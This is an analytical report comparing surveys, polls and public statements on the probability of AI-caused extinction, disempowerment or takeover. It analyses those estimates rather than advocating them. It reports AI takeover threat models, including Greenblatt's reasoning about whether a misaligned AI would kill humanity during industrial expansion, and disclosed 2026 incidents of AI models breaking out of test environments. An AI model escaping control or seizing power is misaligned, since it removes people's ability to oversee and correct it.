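AI safety researchers usually give higher estimates than machine learning researchers or superforecasters, but by how much depends on the survey. Their median estimate was 25% in 2026 and ranged from 10% to 30% in two older surveys. Nobody has surveyed the heads of AI companies, so their views are known only from interviews, speeches and posts. Their estimates range from under 0.01% to about 50%, and few of them refer to the same event.

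### The 2026 summit survey

In February 2026, the organisers of the Centre for Effective Altruism's Summit on Existential Security asked people who were about to attend, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Fifty-nine people agreed to make their answers public. The median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the middle half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%.

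The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among machine learning researchers. The most common answers were between 20% and 29%, but nine people said 70% or more, which raises the mean well above the median.

The question doesn't mention AI, so a nuclear war or a natural pandemic that ended humanity would count too. One respondent wrote that most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed. Given what the attendees work on, AI probably accounts for most of the 25%, but their figure for AI alone must be somewhat lower.

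Respondents also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One put the chance of extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was a much greater danger, but added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another would not call it disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future, even if no humans were left. Two people who expect the same future could therefore give quite different answers.

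People would cause some of the disempowerment they had in mind. When the organisers asked which problems deserved more money and staff, 43 of the 59 chose more for preventing humans from using AI to seize power, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. For takeover by misaligned AI, they leaned very slightly towards less of both. They may have thought that misaligned AI already got enough attention, not that it was the smaller danger.

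The organisers also asked when there would be a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence, which they defined as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2033. Attendees who expected it sooner tended to give higher estimates of the risk, but the link was weak. The correlation was −0.25, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none, so expected timing accounts for about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates. With 59 people, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in eighteen.

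Timing may still matter to the wider disagreement. Nobody at the summit gave a date later than 2045, so the survey can't show how someone who expects such AI in 2090 would rate the risk.

The organisers also chose whom to invite, and one commenter on the results guessed that the invited group represented about 30% of the thinking on the subject.

### Two older surveys

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism about AI. The others worked at places such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Both questions asked for the chance that the future would be worth "drastically less" than it might have been, but they named different causes:

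| Cause | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research | 20% | about 30% |
| AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended | 30% | about 40% |

Neither question had a deadline, and the outcome they described is broader than extinction or disempowerment. One respondent complained that the wording could mean either the destruction of the world or a future far better than the present but worse than it could have been, and answered 20% to both questions as a compromise. Bensinger said afterwards that he would count the loss of a tenth of the future's potential value, while some readers had taken "drastically" to mean the loss of nearly all of it.

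Answers varied widely by employer. On the question about AI systems not doing what people wanted, the median was 70% among the five respondents from MIRI and 26% among those who named another employer. Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a scenario close to the one in his question about insufficient research. Only 11 of the 19 such researchers who responded (58%) did. He had overestimated how worried his colleagues were, much as strong believers in AI risk did in the XPT.

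Another team released results at about the same time from a survey of 75 researchers in AI safety and strategy. Their median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, and the mean was 23%. The median for a catastrophe within 50 years was 5%. The 10% is only a third of Bensinger's 30%, even though the team counted deliberate misuse of AI as well as AI that went wrong, which should have made its figures higher than his.

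The difference may be partly because 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with 1 of 43 in the other survey. Bensinger's respondents also knew that he was very worried, which could have influenced who replied and what they wrote. Bensinger let people write any number, while the other survey used a fixed list of answers, with many more below 10% than above 90%.

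If the 10% was closer to the truth, safety researchers' estimates were not far from those of the machine learning researchers in ESPAI, whose medians were 5% and 10%. Safety researchers may have become more worried since then, but the surveys can't show this because the 2026 organisers asked different people a different question.

### What people at AI companies have said

Everyone in this table held a position at an AI company, or on the board of the foundation behind one, when they gave their estimates.

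| Speaker | Position | Date | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Head of Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Benjamin Mann | Co-founder of Anthropic | July 2025 | 0–10% | p(doom) |
| Elon Musk | Founder of xAI | Date not reported | About 20% | p(doom) |
| Sam Altman | Head of OpenAI | October 2025 | Above zero | p(doom) |
| Demis Hassabis | Head of Google DeepMind | February 2024 | Above zero | p(doom) |
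| Yann LeCun | Chief AI scientist at Meta | April 2024 | Below 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity |
| Evan Hubinger | Head of alignment science at Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI Foundation board member | November 2026 | About 10% | AI takeover within one year |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI Foundation board member | November 2026 | About 50% | AI takeover within three years, if development goes as fast as possible |

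Amodei gave his 25% on stage in Washington when an interviewer asked for his p(doom), a term he said he hates, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* reported that he also gave a 75% chance that things go "really, really well". Taken literally, those two numbers leave no chance of a mixed outcome. He was probably conveying a rough balance of hope and danger, so it would be a mistake to treat the 25% as a considered estimate of any particular disaster.

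His earlier range of 10 to 25% was for a different outcome, that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). That could include a disaster from which people eventually recover, so his move from the range to 25% does not necessarily mean he has become more worried. In January 2026 he published a 38-page essay that, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), warned of civilisation-level damage unless people act quickly and wisely.

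Musk's estimate is even less clear. Axios reports around 20%, while Grey and Segerie list 10 to 30%, and neither gives the date or the outcome he meant. He may have given different estimates on different occasions.

Hubinger's statement is the most precise in the table because he specified both literal extinction and a time frame. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote on X that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends, but he gave no probability. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of this at more than 10% within the next decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

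Hubinger gave only a lower limit, "more than 10%", so his actual estimate could be 11% or 60%. Even 10% is over 300 times the superforecasters' 0.03% for extinction from AI by 2050, and his forecast period ends about fourteen years earlier than theirs. Both figures are for extinction, so differences in definition can't explain much of the gap. But the superforecasters answered four years before him and might give a higher number now.

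Critics said the Anthropic posts were hype meant to raise the company's value shortly before it sold shares to the public. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he no longer stood to gain. Fortune (2026) noted that Hubinger was still an employee.

Samuel Marks, another Anthropic research lead, added that more senior employees are generally more concerned. He gave no figures, and Mann, one of the company's founders, had estimated only 0 to 10% the year before. Among the researchers surveyed in ESPAI, seniority, measured by citations, made little difference. Anthropic may be unusual, but only an internal survey could show this.

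Christiano helped invent the method of training AI systems on human feedback, and he joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee in September 2026. Opening a series of lectures in Toronto on 9 November, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover: AI systems with goals of their own would be in charge of what happens on Earth, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. He thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during or soon after a takeover, but didn't give a probability of extinction.

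His estimate of about 50% applies only if companies develop AI as fast as they can. He hoped the true risk was lower because governments might slow them down, though he said it would still be exceptionally high.

A week later, Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, the two figures imply at least a 30% chance of a takeover within that year once superintelligence existed.

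Christiano has apparently become more worried since April 2023, when he put the chance of an AI takeover at about 20% without such a short deadline. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports two of his reasons: AI systems had produced hundreds of new mathematical results in about a month, and METR had found that progress at Anthropic was speeding up. Christiano stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen, so neither number is OpenAI's estimate.

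### Very low numbers, and no numbers

LeCun is the best-known sceptic. In 2024 he said AI was less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity, and he has more recently called doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios. The superforecasters thought AI was less likely than nuclear war to cause a catastrophe, but more likely to cause extinction.

LeCun has since left Meta and founded his own company, AMI Labs. In May 2026, Fortune (2026) reported his objections to warnings about AI and jobs. He advised people not to listen to chief executives, who have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". He also said that some high school students were depressed because they had read that AI would cause human extinction. If so, that is a reason to speak carefully about extinction, but it doesn't affect how likely extinction is.

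In 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen gave an even lower estimate than LeCun, 0%, though he probably meant that the chance was too small to worry about.

Altman and Hassabis have both said the risk is above zero without giving a number. Altman called it big enough to take seriously, and Hassabis said it was worth researching very carefully. But Altman has also used stronger language than some people who put the risk at 20%. Scher and colleagues quote him calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". A list of p(doom) figures has to leave him out or record him as "above 0%", and neither shows how worried he is.

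### Scientists outside the companies

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with LeCun. Neither runs an AI company, so their estimates raise less concern about commercial motives than the executives' do.

Hinton's 10 to 20% estimate is for human extinction, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. In June 2024, he said that his own view of the danger was above 50%, and that he reached the lower range by taking other people's opinions into account. This is sensible when well-informed colleagues disagree, but his published figure already includes some of their optimism, so anyone who averages it with their estimates counts that optimism twice.

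Bengio said in 2023 that there was a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic". Unusually, he gave some of his reasoning. He thought there was a 50% chance of AI reaching human-level abilities within ten years, and a more than 50% chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying the two gives more than 25%, so he must have allowed for something else, perhaps the chance that humanity would fight off such an attack.

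Hinton, Bengio and LeCun did much of the work that made modern AI possible, but their knowledge of neural networks hasn't led them to agree on the risk. Bengio's estimate is at least 2,000 times LeCun's.

Other scientists have said that their estimates depend on definitions or assumptions. In October 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a range of 5 to 50%, depending on what counts as doom. That month Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Safety Institute, said 50%, assuming someone builds superintelligence. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has given a much higher estimate of 99.99%.

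### Why quotations are weaker evidence than surveys

Survey respondents all answer the same question, but someone asked by a journalist for a p(doom) chooses the outcome, the deadline and the assumptions, often without stating them. Details can also be lost when other people copy the number. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%, supposing that very powerful AI arrived soon. Grey and Segerie list him at 50%. They list Christiano at 46%, which is close to his 2023 figure for humanity irreversibly messing up its future and more than twice his figure for a takeover.

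Quoted estimates can also be years old. People still attribute a range of 5 to 50% to Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, based on a 2011 interview.

A bigger problem is that nobody knows how many people stayed silent. Suppose 90 of 100 AI executives think the risk is 1% and never mention it, while the other ten think it is 20% and say so in interviews. A reader who collected every public statement would conclude that executives think the risk is 20%, but the median across all 100 would be 1%.

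Striking estimates also get repeated more often than dull ones. Grey and Segerie list twelve people, most of them famous for being worried about AI and a few for not being worried. If each range is replaced by its midpoint, their median estimate is 20% and the mean is about 38%, compared with a median of 5% in ESPAI. Nobody on the list gave a figure between 0.01% and 10%, where the typical machine learning researcher's answer falls.

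Repetition makes a single opinion look like several. Christiano's warnings in November appeared within six days in Wells's newsletter, in Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, on Patel's podcast and in Constantin's article. These are all about one man, but a reader who came across all of them might feel that alarm was spreading through the industry.

People who give no public estimate could also have high ones. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose milder words for the press and express more fear in private. Bensinger suspected something similar in 2021, because people can sound like careful scientists if they give a low but worrying number, but risk sounding like cranks if they give a high one. If this were common, anonymous surveys should produce higher figures than public statements, but the evidence is mixed. A researcher who kept a database of such estimates ranked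 the results of Bensinger's anonymous survey about fourth highest of roughly fifteen, but three other anonymous surveys had produced lower figures than his.

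## What do the public and national security professionals say?

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI could threaten humanity, but few polls measure how likely they think this is. In a 2026 survey, national security practitioners gave a median probability of 33% that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but most put the probability of human extinction within fifty years below 1%.

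### The polls of September 2026

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports the results of an online poll that Politico commissioned from the London firm Public First. Three other polls from the same month were on similar topics: Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*.

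| Poll | Date | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | Risk that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity | 63% at least moderate (17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate) |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worried |
| YouGov | September | Concern about AI causing the end of humanity | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |
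| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% concerned (38% very, 35% somewhat) |

Some news outlets exaggerated the Politico result. Public First had asked how large the risk was, and a person can call a risk moderate without being terrified of it. But *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) described the answers as fear, and *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) described them as terror.

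Of the four questions, only Politico's and YouGov's were about the end of humanity. The worry in the CBS question would be justified if an AI system killed a single person on its own initiative. Quinnipiac asked about a threat to human survival, and such a threat can last for decades without causing extinction, as the one from nuclear weapons has.

This may partly explain why Quinnipiac's figure is the highest. Even the liberals in YouGov's poll were less likely to express concern than Quinnipiac's respondents as a whole. Also, only 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. When YouGov (2023) asked about AI ending the human race in November 2023, about one in ten people didn't say whether they were concerned.

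People who share a concern may also be thinking of different causes. Quinnipiac found that 52% of respondents worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. Someone who fears a terrorist with an AI-designed virus and someone who fears an AI takeover could both be among the 73%.

### Why 63% is not a probability

Since 2023, YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Concern depends on both how likely a person thinks extinction is and how bad she thinks it would be, so two people who both give it a 1% chance may answer differently.

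Politico's poll comes closer to measuring probability, but words such as "moderate" and "significant" have no fixed value. A surgeon might call a 2% chance of dying in an operation significant, but wouldn't say the same of a 2% chance of rain. In the poll, 37% of people chose an answer stronger than "moderate" and 63% chose "moderate" or stronger, so the median answer was "moderate", which could mean a probability of 1% or 30%.

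"Almost certain" is easier to convert to a number. If the 17% who chose it meant a probability of at least 90%, the public's mean would be at least 15%, even if everyone else meant zero. That is close to the mean of 16.2% in ESPAI. But some of the 17% may have chosen the strongest answer to express alarm and would have given a much lower number if asked for one.

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported on a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction from AI was likely and did not name AI as one of their top two issues.

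By those figures, only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and made AI a top issue. So about two thirds of those who chose AI didn't think extinction likely, and they may have been more worried about jobs. It would still be too strong to say that voters don't care, because they could choose only two issues, and in September 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

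Other polls ask whether people agree that AI "could" end humanity. Anyone who thinks the chance is above zero can agree, including a typical superforecaster.

Some questions also build in an assumption. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults by the firm Bryson Gillette, conducted in autumn 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. About half of respondents thought significant harm to humanity was very likely without safeguards. Someone who expects governments to impose safeguards could give that answer and still think such harm unlikely.

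Comparing dangers avoids some of these problems, because a person who uses strong words for every danger still has to choose between them. In April 2023, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more Americans than AI did. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) surveyed 1,128 adult citizens in August 2025 and let them pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war came first, with 55%. The XPT's superforecasters put AI first, so by this measure they took it more seriously than the public did.

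Few surveys have asked the public for a probability. In an older survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, the median American gave AI about a 15% chance of causing extinction by 2100, three times the median that machine learning researchers gave for a broader outcome. The most common answer, however, was about 1%. FRI found that such estimates depend heavily on the answer format. Its newer panel, LEAP, also collects forecasts from the public.

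### Did the news in September change people's answers?

The Politico poll began five days after Anthropic staff said publicly that AI could kill everyone, and Quinnipiac mentioned recent warnings about rogue AI agents when introducing its results. Such news could plausibly have raised the figures, but a single poll can't show whether it did. A pollster would have to ask the same question before and after the news, and Our World in Data notes that long-running, comparable data on attitudes to AI are rare.

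Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. In September it was 53%. Attitudes had therefore worsened well before the September news, which seems to have made no difference to this answer. Gallup (2026) also found that Americans, especially young adults, became less positive about AI during 2026.

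Daily life is a different subject from extinction, though, and concern about extinction may have moved separately. YouGov's figures for people who were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race went down at first:

| Date | Adults surveyed | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |

The last figure comes from MarketingProfs, which also reports that 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned.

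The share among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share among conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The comparison covers about three years, so it doesn't show how much of the change came in the final weeks.

Much of the rise may have been recent. In early 2026, 41% of respondents to a YouGov poll were concerned that any technology would end the human race. AI is a technology, so if people answered consistently, no more than 41% would have been concerned about AI alone. In September, concern about AI was slightly above 41% even among conservatives, and 20 points above it among liberals. But people often find a named cause more alarming than a vague one, as with the earthquake and the flood, so the earlier question may have understated their concern about AI.

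The September news may have affected people differently depending on their politics. Conservatives' concern did not change, possibly because President Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from 18 to 21 September, reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The gap was smaller in the Politico poll, where 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk.

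In the Politico poll, at least one American in eight saw a moderate or greater risk from AI without being convinced that AI leaders who warned of human deaths were sincere. While 63% saw that level of risk, only about half thought the leaders believed what they were saying, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

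### National security practitioners

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, asked people who work on defence, intelligence and diplomacy for probabilities. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 111 people, collected between 30 April and 15 July 2026. IST sent 350 invitations through professional networks and recommendations from participants, and offered $150 for a survey of 30 to 50 minutes. Of the respondents, 87% had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years.

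The national security professionals surveyed work outside AI research, but more than 93% had dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% worked on the risks and opportunities of AI as part of their jobs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that the sample may include too many people who already consider AI an important issue. The Future of Life Institute funded the survey, and FRI helped design it.

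| Outcome | Deadline | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI operates outside human control | Within ten years | Median 33%, middle half 15% to 75% |
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people | Before 2050 | 40% gave at least a 5% chance, 26% at least 10% |
| AI causes human extinction | Within 50 years | A majority gave less than 1% |

The 40% figure comes from a press statement, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). It also wrongly says that 33% of respondents expected AI to escape human control within ten years. The 33% was the median probability respondents gave, and 87% of them gave at least a 10% chance.

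It is hard to know what respondents meant by losing control. The press statement describes AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it", but the full report leaves out that condition. If respondents meant that humanity as a whole would lose control, 33% within ten years would be a more alarming forecast than the AI safety leaders' 25% for extinction or disempowerment by 2100. Many probably imagined something smaller, such as a single system that its operators couldn't shut down.

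The other answers fit this milder reading. A respondent who put the chance of losing control at 33% and of a catastrophe at 3% would have to think that no more than about one loss of control in eleven leads to ten million deaths by 2050. That is easier to believe if losing control means one runaway system than if it means AI systems have taken over the world.

IST's threshold for a catastrophe was also much lower, at ten million deaths, which is about an eightieth of the threshold FRI used in the XPT. By most estimates of excess deaths, COVID-19 passed it. Yet only 40% of the practitioners gave a catastrophe of that size at least a 5% chance by 2050, while half of the AI experts in the XPT gave at least 5% to FRI's far larger one. On extinction, the practitioners' answers look more like the superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 than the XPT experts' 3%. If the sample leaned towards people who worry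 about AI, a typical group of security officials might give even lower figures.

The practitioners gave low extinction figures even though they expected AI to progress quickly. Their median date for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every field was 2032, about the same as the 2033 that safety leaders gave at the 2026 summit for AI that could do most jobs. Like the public, they were most worried about people using AI to cause harm. When they ranked AI threats to US national security, 72% put deliberate misuse by adversaries in their top three, and 39% included humans gradually handing over decisions to AI.

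IST claims that most respondents thought the risk of catastrophe was at or above the highest level they would accept in return for American leadership in AI. The figure is 61% of the 56 people, out of 111, who gave a definite answer to both questions, or about 34 people. Of the 56, 45% put the risk in a higher range than their limit. Another 16% put both in the same range, so their estimate of the risk could have been slightly below their limit.

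All these answers may already be out of date. In July and August 2026, AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed several incidents in which AI models broke out of test environments and acted against real computer systems. Tkeshelashvili said in the press statement that the incidents came after the survey closed and that she was sure they would have influenced the results.

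## Do the surveys ask about the same event?

The surveys mostly ask about different events. In the best-known comparison, machine learning researchers gave a 5% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, while superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance of AI leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive. But wording can't explain all of the disagreement, because the AI experts in the XPT answered the same question as the superforecasters and gave 3%.

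### The wordings side by side

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI estimated the chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives LEAP experts' estimates for a global catastrophe under slow and rapid AI progress. A Metaculus question by the user lbiii (2024), *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, uses the XPT's threshold, and 76 forecasters have answered it.

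| Source | Outcome | Deadline | Condition | Cause | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, broad | Extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | None | None | AI advances | 5% |
| ESPAI, loss of control | Same as the broad question | None | None | Human inability to control AI | 10% |
| ESPAI, hundred-year | Same as the broad question | 100 years | None | AI advances | 5% |
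| ESPAI, overall impact | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | None | High-level machine intelligence exists at some point | That machine intelligence | 5% |
| 2026 summit | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | None | Any | 25% |
| XPT, extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | None | AI | Superforecasters 0.38%, AI experts 3% |
| XPT, catastrophe | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | None | AI | Superforecasters 2.13%, AI experts 12% |
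| XPT follow-up | Extinction | 2100 | Artificial general intelligence by 2070 | Any | Superforecasters 1%, AI experts 6% |
| Metaculus | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | None | AI | 2% |
| FRI collaboration | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | None | AI | Sceptics 0.12%, worried experts 20% |
| LEAP | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | Slow AI progress | AI | Experts 2% |
| Samotsvety | AI takeover | 2100 | No other catastrophe first | Misaligned AI | 25% |

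Very few of these figures differ in only one column of the table. Even specialists list estimates for different events side by side. Hadshar puts the XPT's extinction forecasts beside the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% estimate for "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential" by 2120, though she says in a note that his definition is broader. News reports seldom mention such differences. When p(doom) figures spread online in September 2026, Axios summarised them as 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher for "AI catastrophe", a term that could describe the event in almost any row of the table.

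### What people mean by disempowerment

Some of the summit's attendees explained what they took disempowerment to mean. One counted only futures in which humanity had lost control and few or none of its values survived. This attendee would not count a deliberate handover to a successor species that kept many human values, even if AI systems made all the decisions. Another expected competition between companies and countries to produce superintelligence, couldn't see how humans would keep control of something so much more capable, and seems to have counted the loss of control alone as disempowerment. A third found the term hard to define and asked how much control most of us have even today over how we spend our time.

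These readings can change an answer a lot. Suppose an attendee gives an 8% chance to extinction, 10% to a future where machines rule and human values are lost, and 12% to one where machines rule but look after people well. She will answer 18% if she thinks disempowerment has to be bad to count, and 30% if she thinks any permanent loss of control counts.

ESPAI's wording was narrower than the summit's. Its respondents estimated the chance of disempowerment "of the human species" that was as "severe" as extinction. "Severe" should rule out a pleasant life under benevolent machines, and "of the human species" arguably rules out a permanent human dictatorship, since the dictator would be human. The summit's organisers used neither phrase, and many of their respondents were worried about people using AI to seize power permanently. Both differences would tend to make the summit's figure higher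 than ESPAI's, but nobody knows by how much.

### From takeover to extinction

Two people at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, have given estimates that together show how much the choice of outcome matters. Buck Shlegeris, who runs it, wrote in a comment on the summit results that he put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt put the chance of human extinction at around 25% if misaligned AI systems take over. Multiplying the two gives the chance of extinction by this route:

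0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0875, or about 9%

So the same person could give takeover a 35% chance and extinction a 9% chance. The 35% is about 90 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, while the 9% is about 23 times that figure.

The 9% combines two people's numbers, although Shlegeris said he mostly agreed with Greenblatt's notes. It includes only takeovers within the next ten years, but Greenblatt counts extinction at any time within 300 years of the takeover. He has said that he imagines most deaths happening within a few years but that full extinction could take considerably longer, so some of the 9% is for extinction after 2100. The estimate excludes any extinction that people cause by misusing AI.

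Greenblatt's 25% depends mostly on whether AI systems would have any reason to keep people alive. He thinks systems with complete power and no such reason would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion, for instance by boiling the oceans. But sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a year and use less than a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually reach, so even a slight preference for human survival could be enough. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that AI systems would have at least a slight motive to spare people, either because they cared a little themselves or because others who cared, such as aliens, might reward them.

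He then allows for ways a slight motive could fail, such as several AI systems racing each other and being unable to agree to slow down. After also allowing for systems with stronger motives, he arrives at a 15% chance of extinction from industrial expansion. He adds about 4% for systems that actively want to kill people and about 5% for killing during a takeover or to secure power afterwards, for a total of roughly a quarter.

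Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and small changes in his assumptions would greatly change the answer. One reader put the chance that AI systems would care even a little about people at no more than 10 to 15%. If that is right, and systems that don't care kill everyone, at least 85% of takeovers would end in extinction. Shlegeris's 35% chance of takeover would then imply a 30% chance of extinction instead of 9%.

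There is no standard way to convert the probability of one disaster into the probability of another. In the XPT, both groups thought extinction much less likely than a global catastrophe. But Hadshar also cites an older survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that gave the same figure, 5%, for superintelligent AI killing a billion people and for it killing everyone. Metaculus forecasters at first gave 1.9% for "extinction", defined as AI reducing the population by more than 95%, which could leave almost 400 million people alive. Forecasters on the site later gave 2% for a fall below 5,000 people. Different people answered at different times, so they may not have contradicted themselves, but forecasters don't seem to have adjusted much for the number of survivors.

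### From one deadline to another

The hundred-year question in ESPAI covers the period to 2123, while the XPT's forecasts end in 2100. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of disaster over *n* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*, where *r* is the yearly risk. A 5% risk over 100 years means a yearly risk of about 0.05%. Over the 77 years from 2023 to 2100, that comes to:

1 − 0.95^(77/100) ≈ 3.9%

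The earlier deadline lowers the researchers' figure from 5% to 3.9%, which is about 10 times the superforecasters' figure rather than about 13 times.

Few forecasters seem to believe that the yearly risk is constant, though assuming so simplifies the arithmetic. The superforecasters expected it to grow. At a constant rate, their 0.38% by 2100 would imply more than 0.03% by 2030, over 300 times the figure they gave. Their forecasts for 2050 and 2100 imply an average risk of about 0.007% a year in the second half of the century. Another 23 years at that rate would raise their total from 0.38% to about 0.54%, still far below 5%.

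The assumption of a constant yearly risk fails in the other direction for people who expect disaster soon. It would turn Shlegeris's 35% over ten years into 96% over 77 years. But if he thinks the danger is concentrated in the period when AI overtakes people, he could give a figure only slightly above 35% for the whole century without contradicting himself.

Deadlines matter more when they are far apart. Hadshar reports that in the XPT follow-up that assumed artificial general intelligence by 2070, superforecasters gave a median probability of extinction of 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while experts gave 6% and 7%. Extending the deadline by a century reduced the gap from sixfold to a little over twofold. These answers could include extinction from causes other than AI.

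Machine learning researchers' answers changed much less with the deadline. ESPAI's median was 5% with or without the hundred-year limit. Superforecasters' figure might rise noticeably if they had no deadline, but setting one for researchers would probably not lower theirs by much.

### Questions that assume advanced AI exists

Some questions tell people to assume that a particular kind of AI gets built. This usually raises their answers, because they no longer have to allow for the chance that it doesn't. If only human-level AI could cause extinction, then:

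P(extinction) = P(human-level AI is built) × P(extinction, given that it is built)

Suppose a forecaster thinks human-level AI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2070 and a 5% chance of causing extinction if it does. She should answer 2% when asked how likely it is that such AI will arrive by then and cause extinction, and 5% when the question assumes it has arrived, even though her beliefs are the same in both cases.

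The less likely respondents think an assumption is, the more it can raise their estimates. LEAP's experts gave a global catastrophe from AI by 2030 a 0.08% chance if AI progressed slowly and a 1% chance if it progressed rapidly, more than twelve times as much. The Forecasting Research Institute puts the typical difference between the two scenarios at about five times. Assuming something that people already expect should make little difference. This may be why ESPAI's median was 5% whether or not respondents were asked to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist "at some point". With no deadline, many of them may have thought it almost certain to arrive.

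Answers can also depend on how a survey defines advanced AI. In the XPT follow-up, FRI also asked people to assume "transformative AI" by 2070, meaning that the world economy in some year was more than 15% larger than in any earlier year. The experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 3% under that assumption, half their median when they assumed artificial general intelligence. The superforecasters' median was 1% under both assumptions. Only 23 experts answered, so the difference between their two medians may be partly chance, but someone could reasonably fear a machine that replaces all human labour more than a year of very fast growth.

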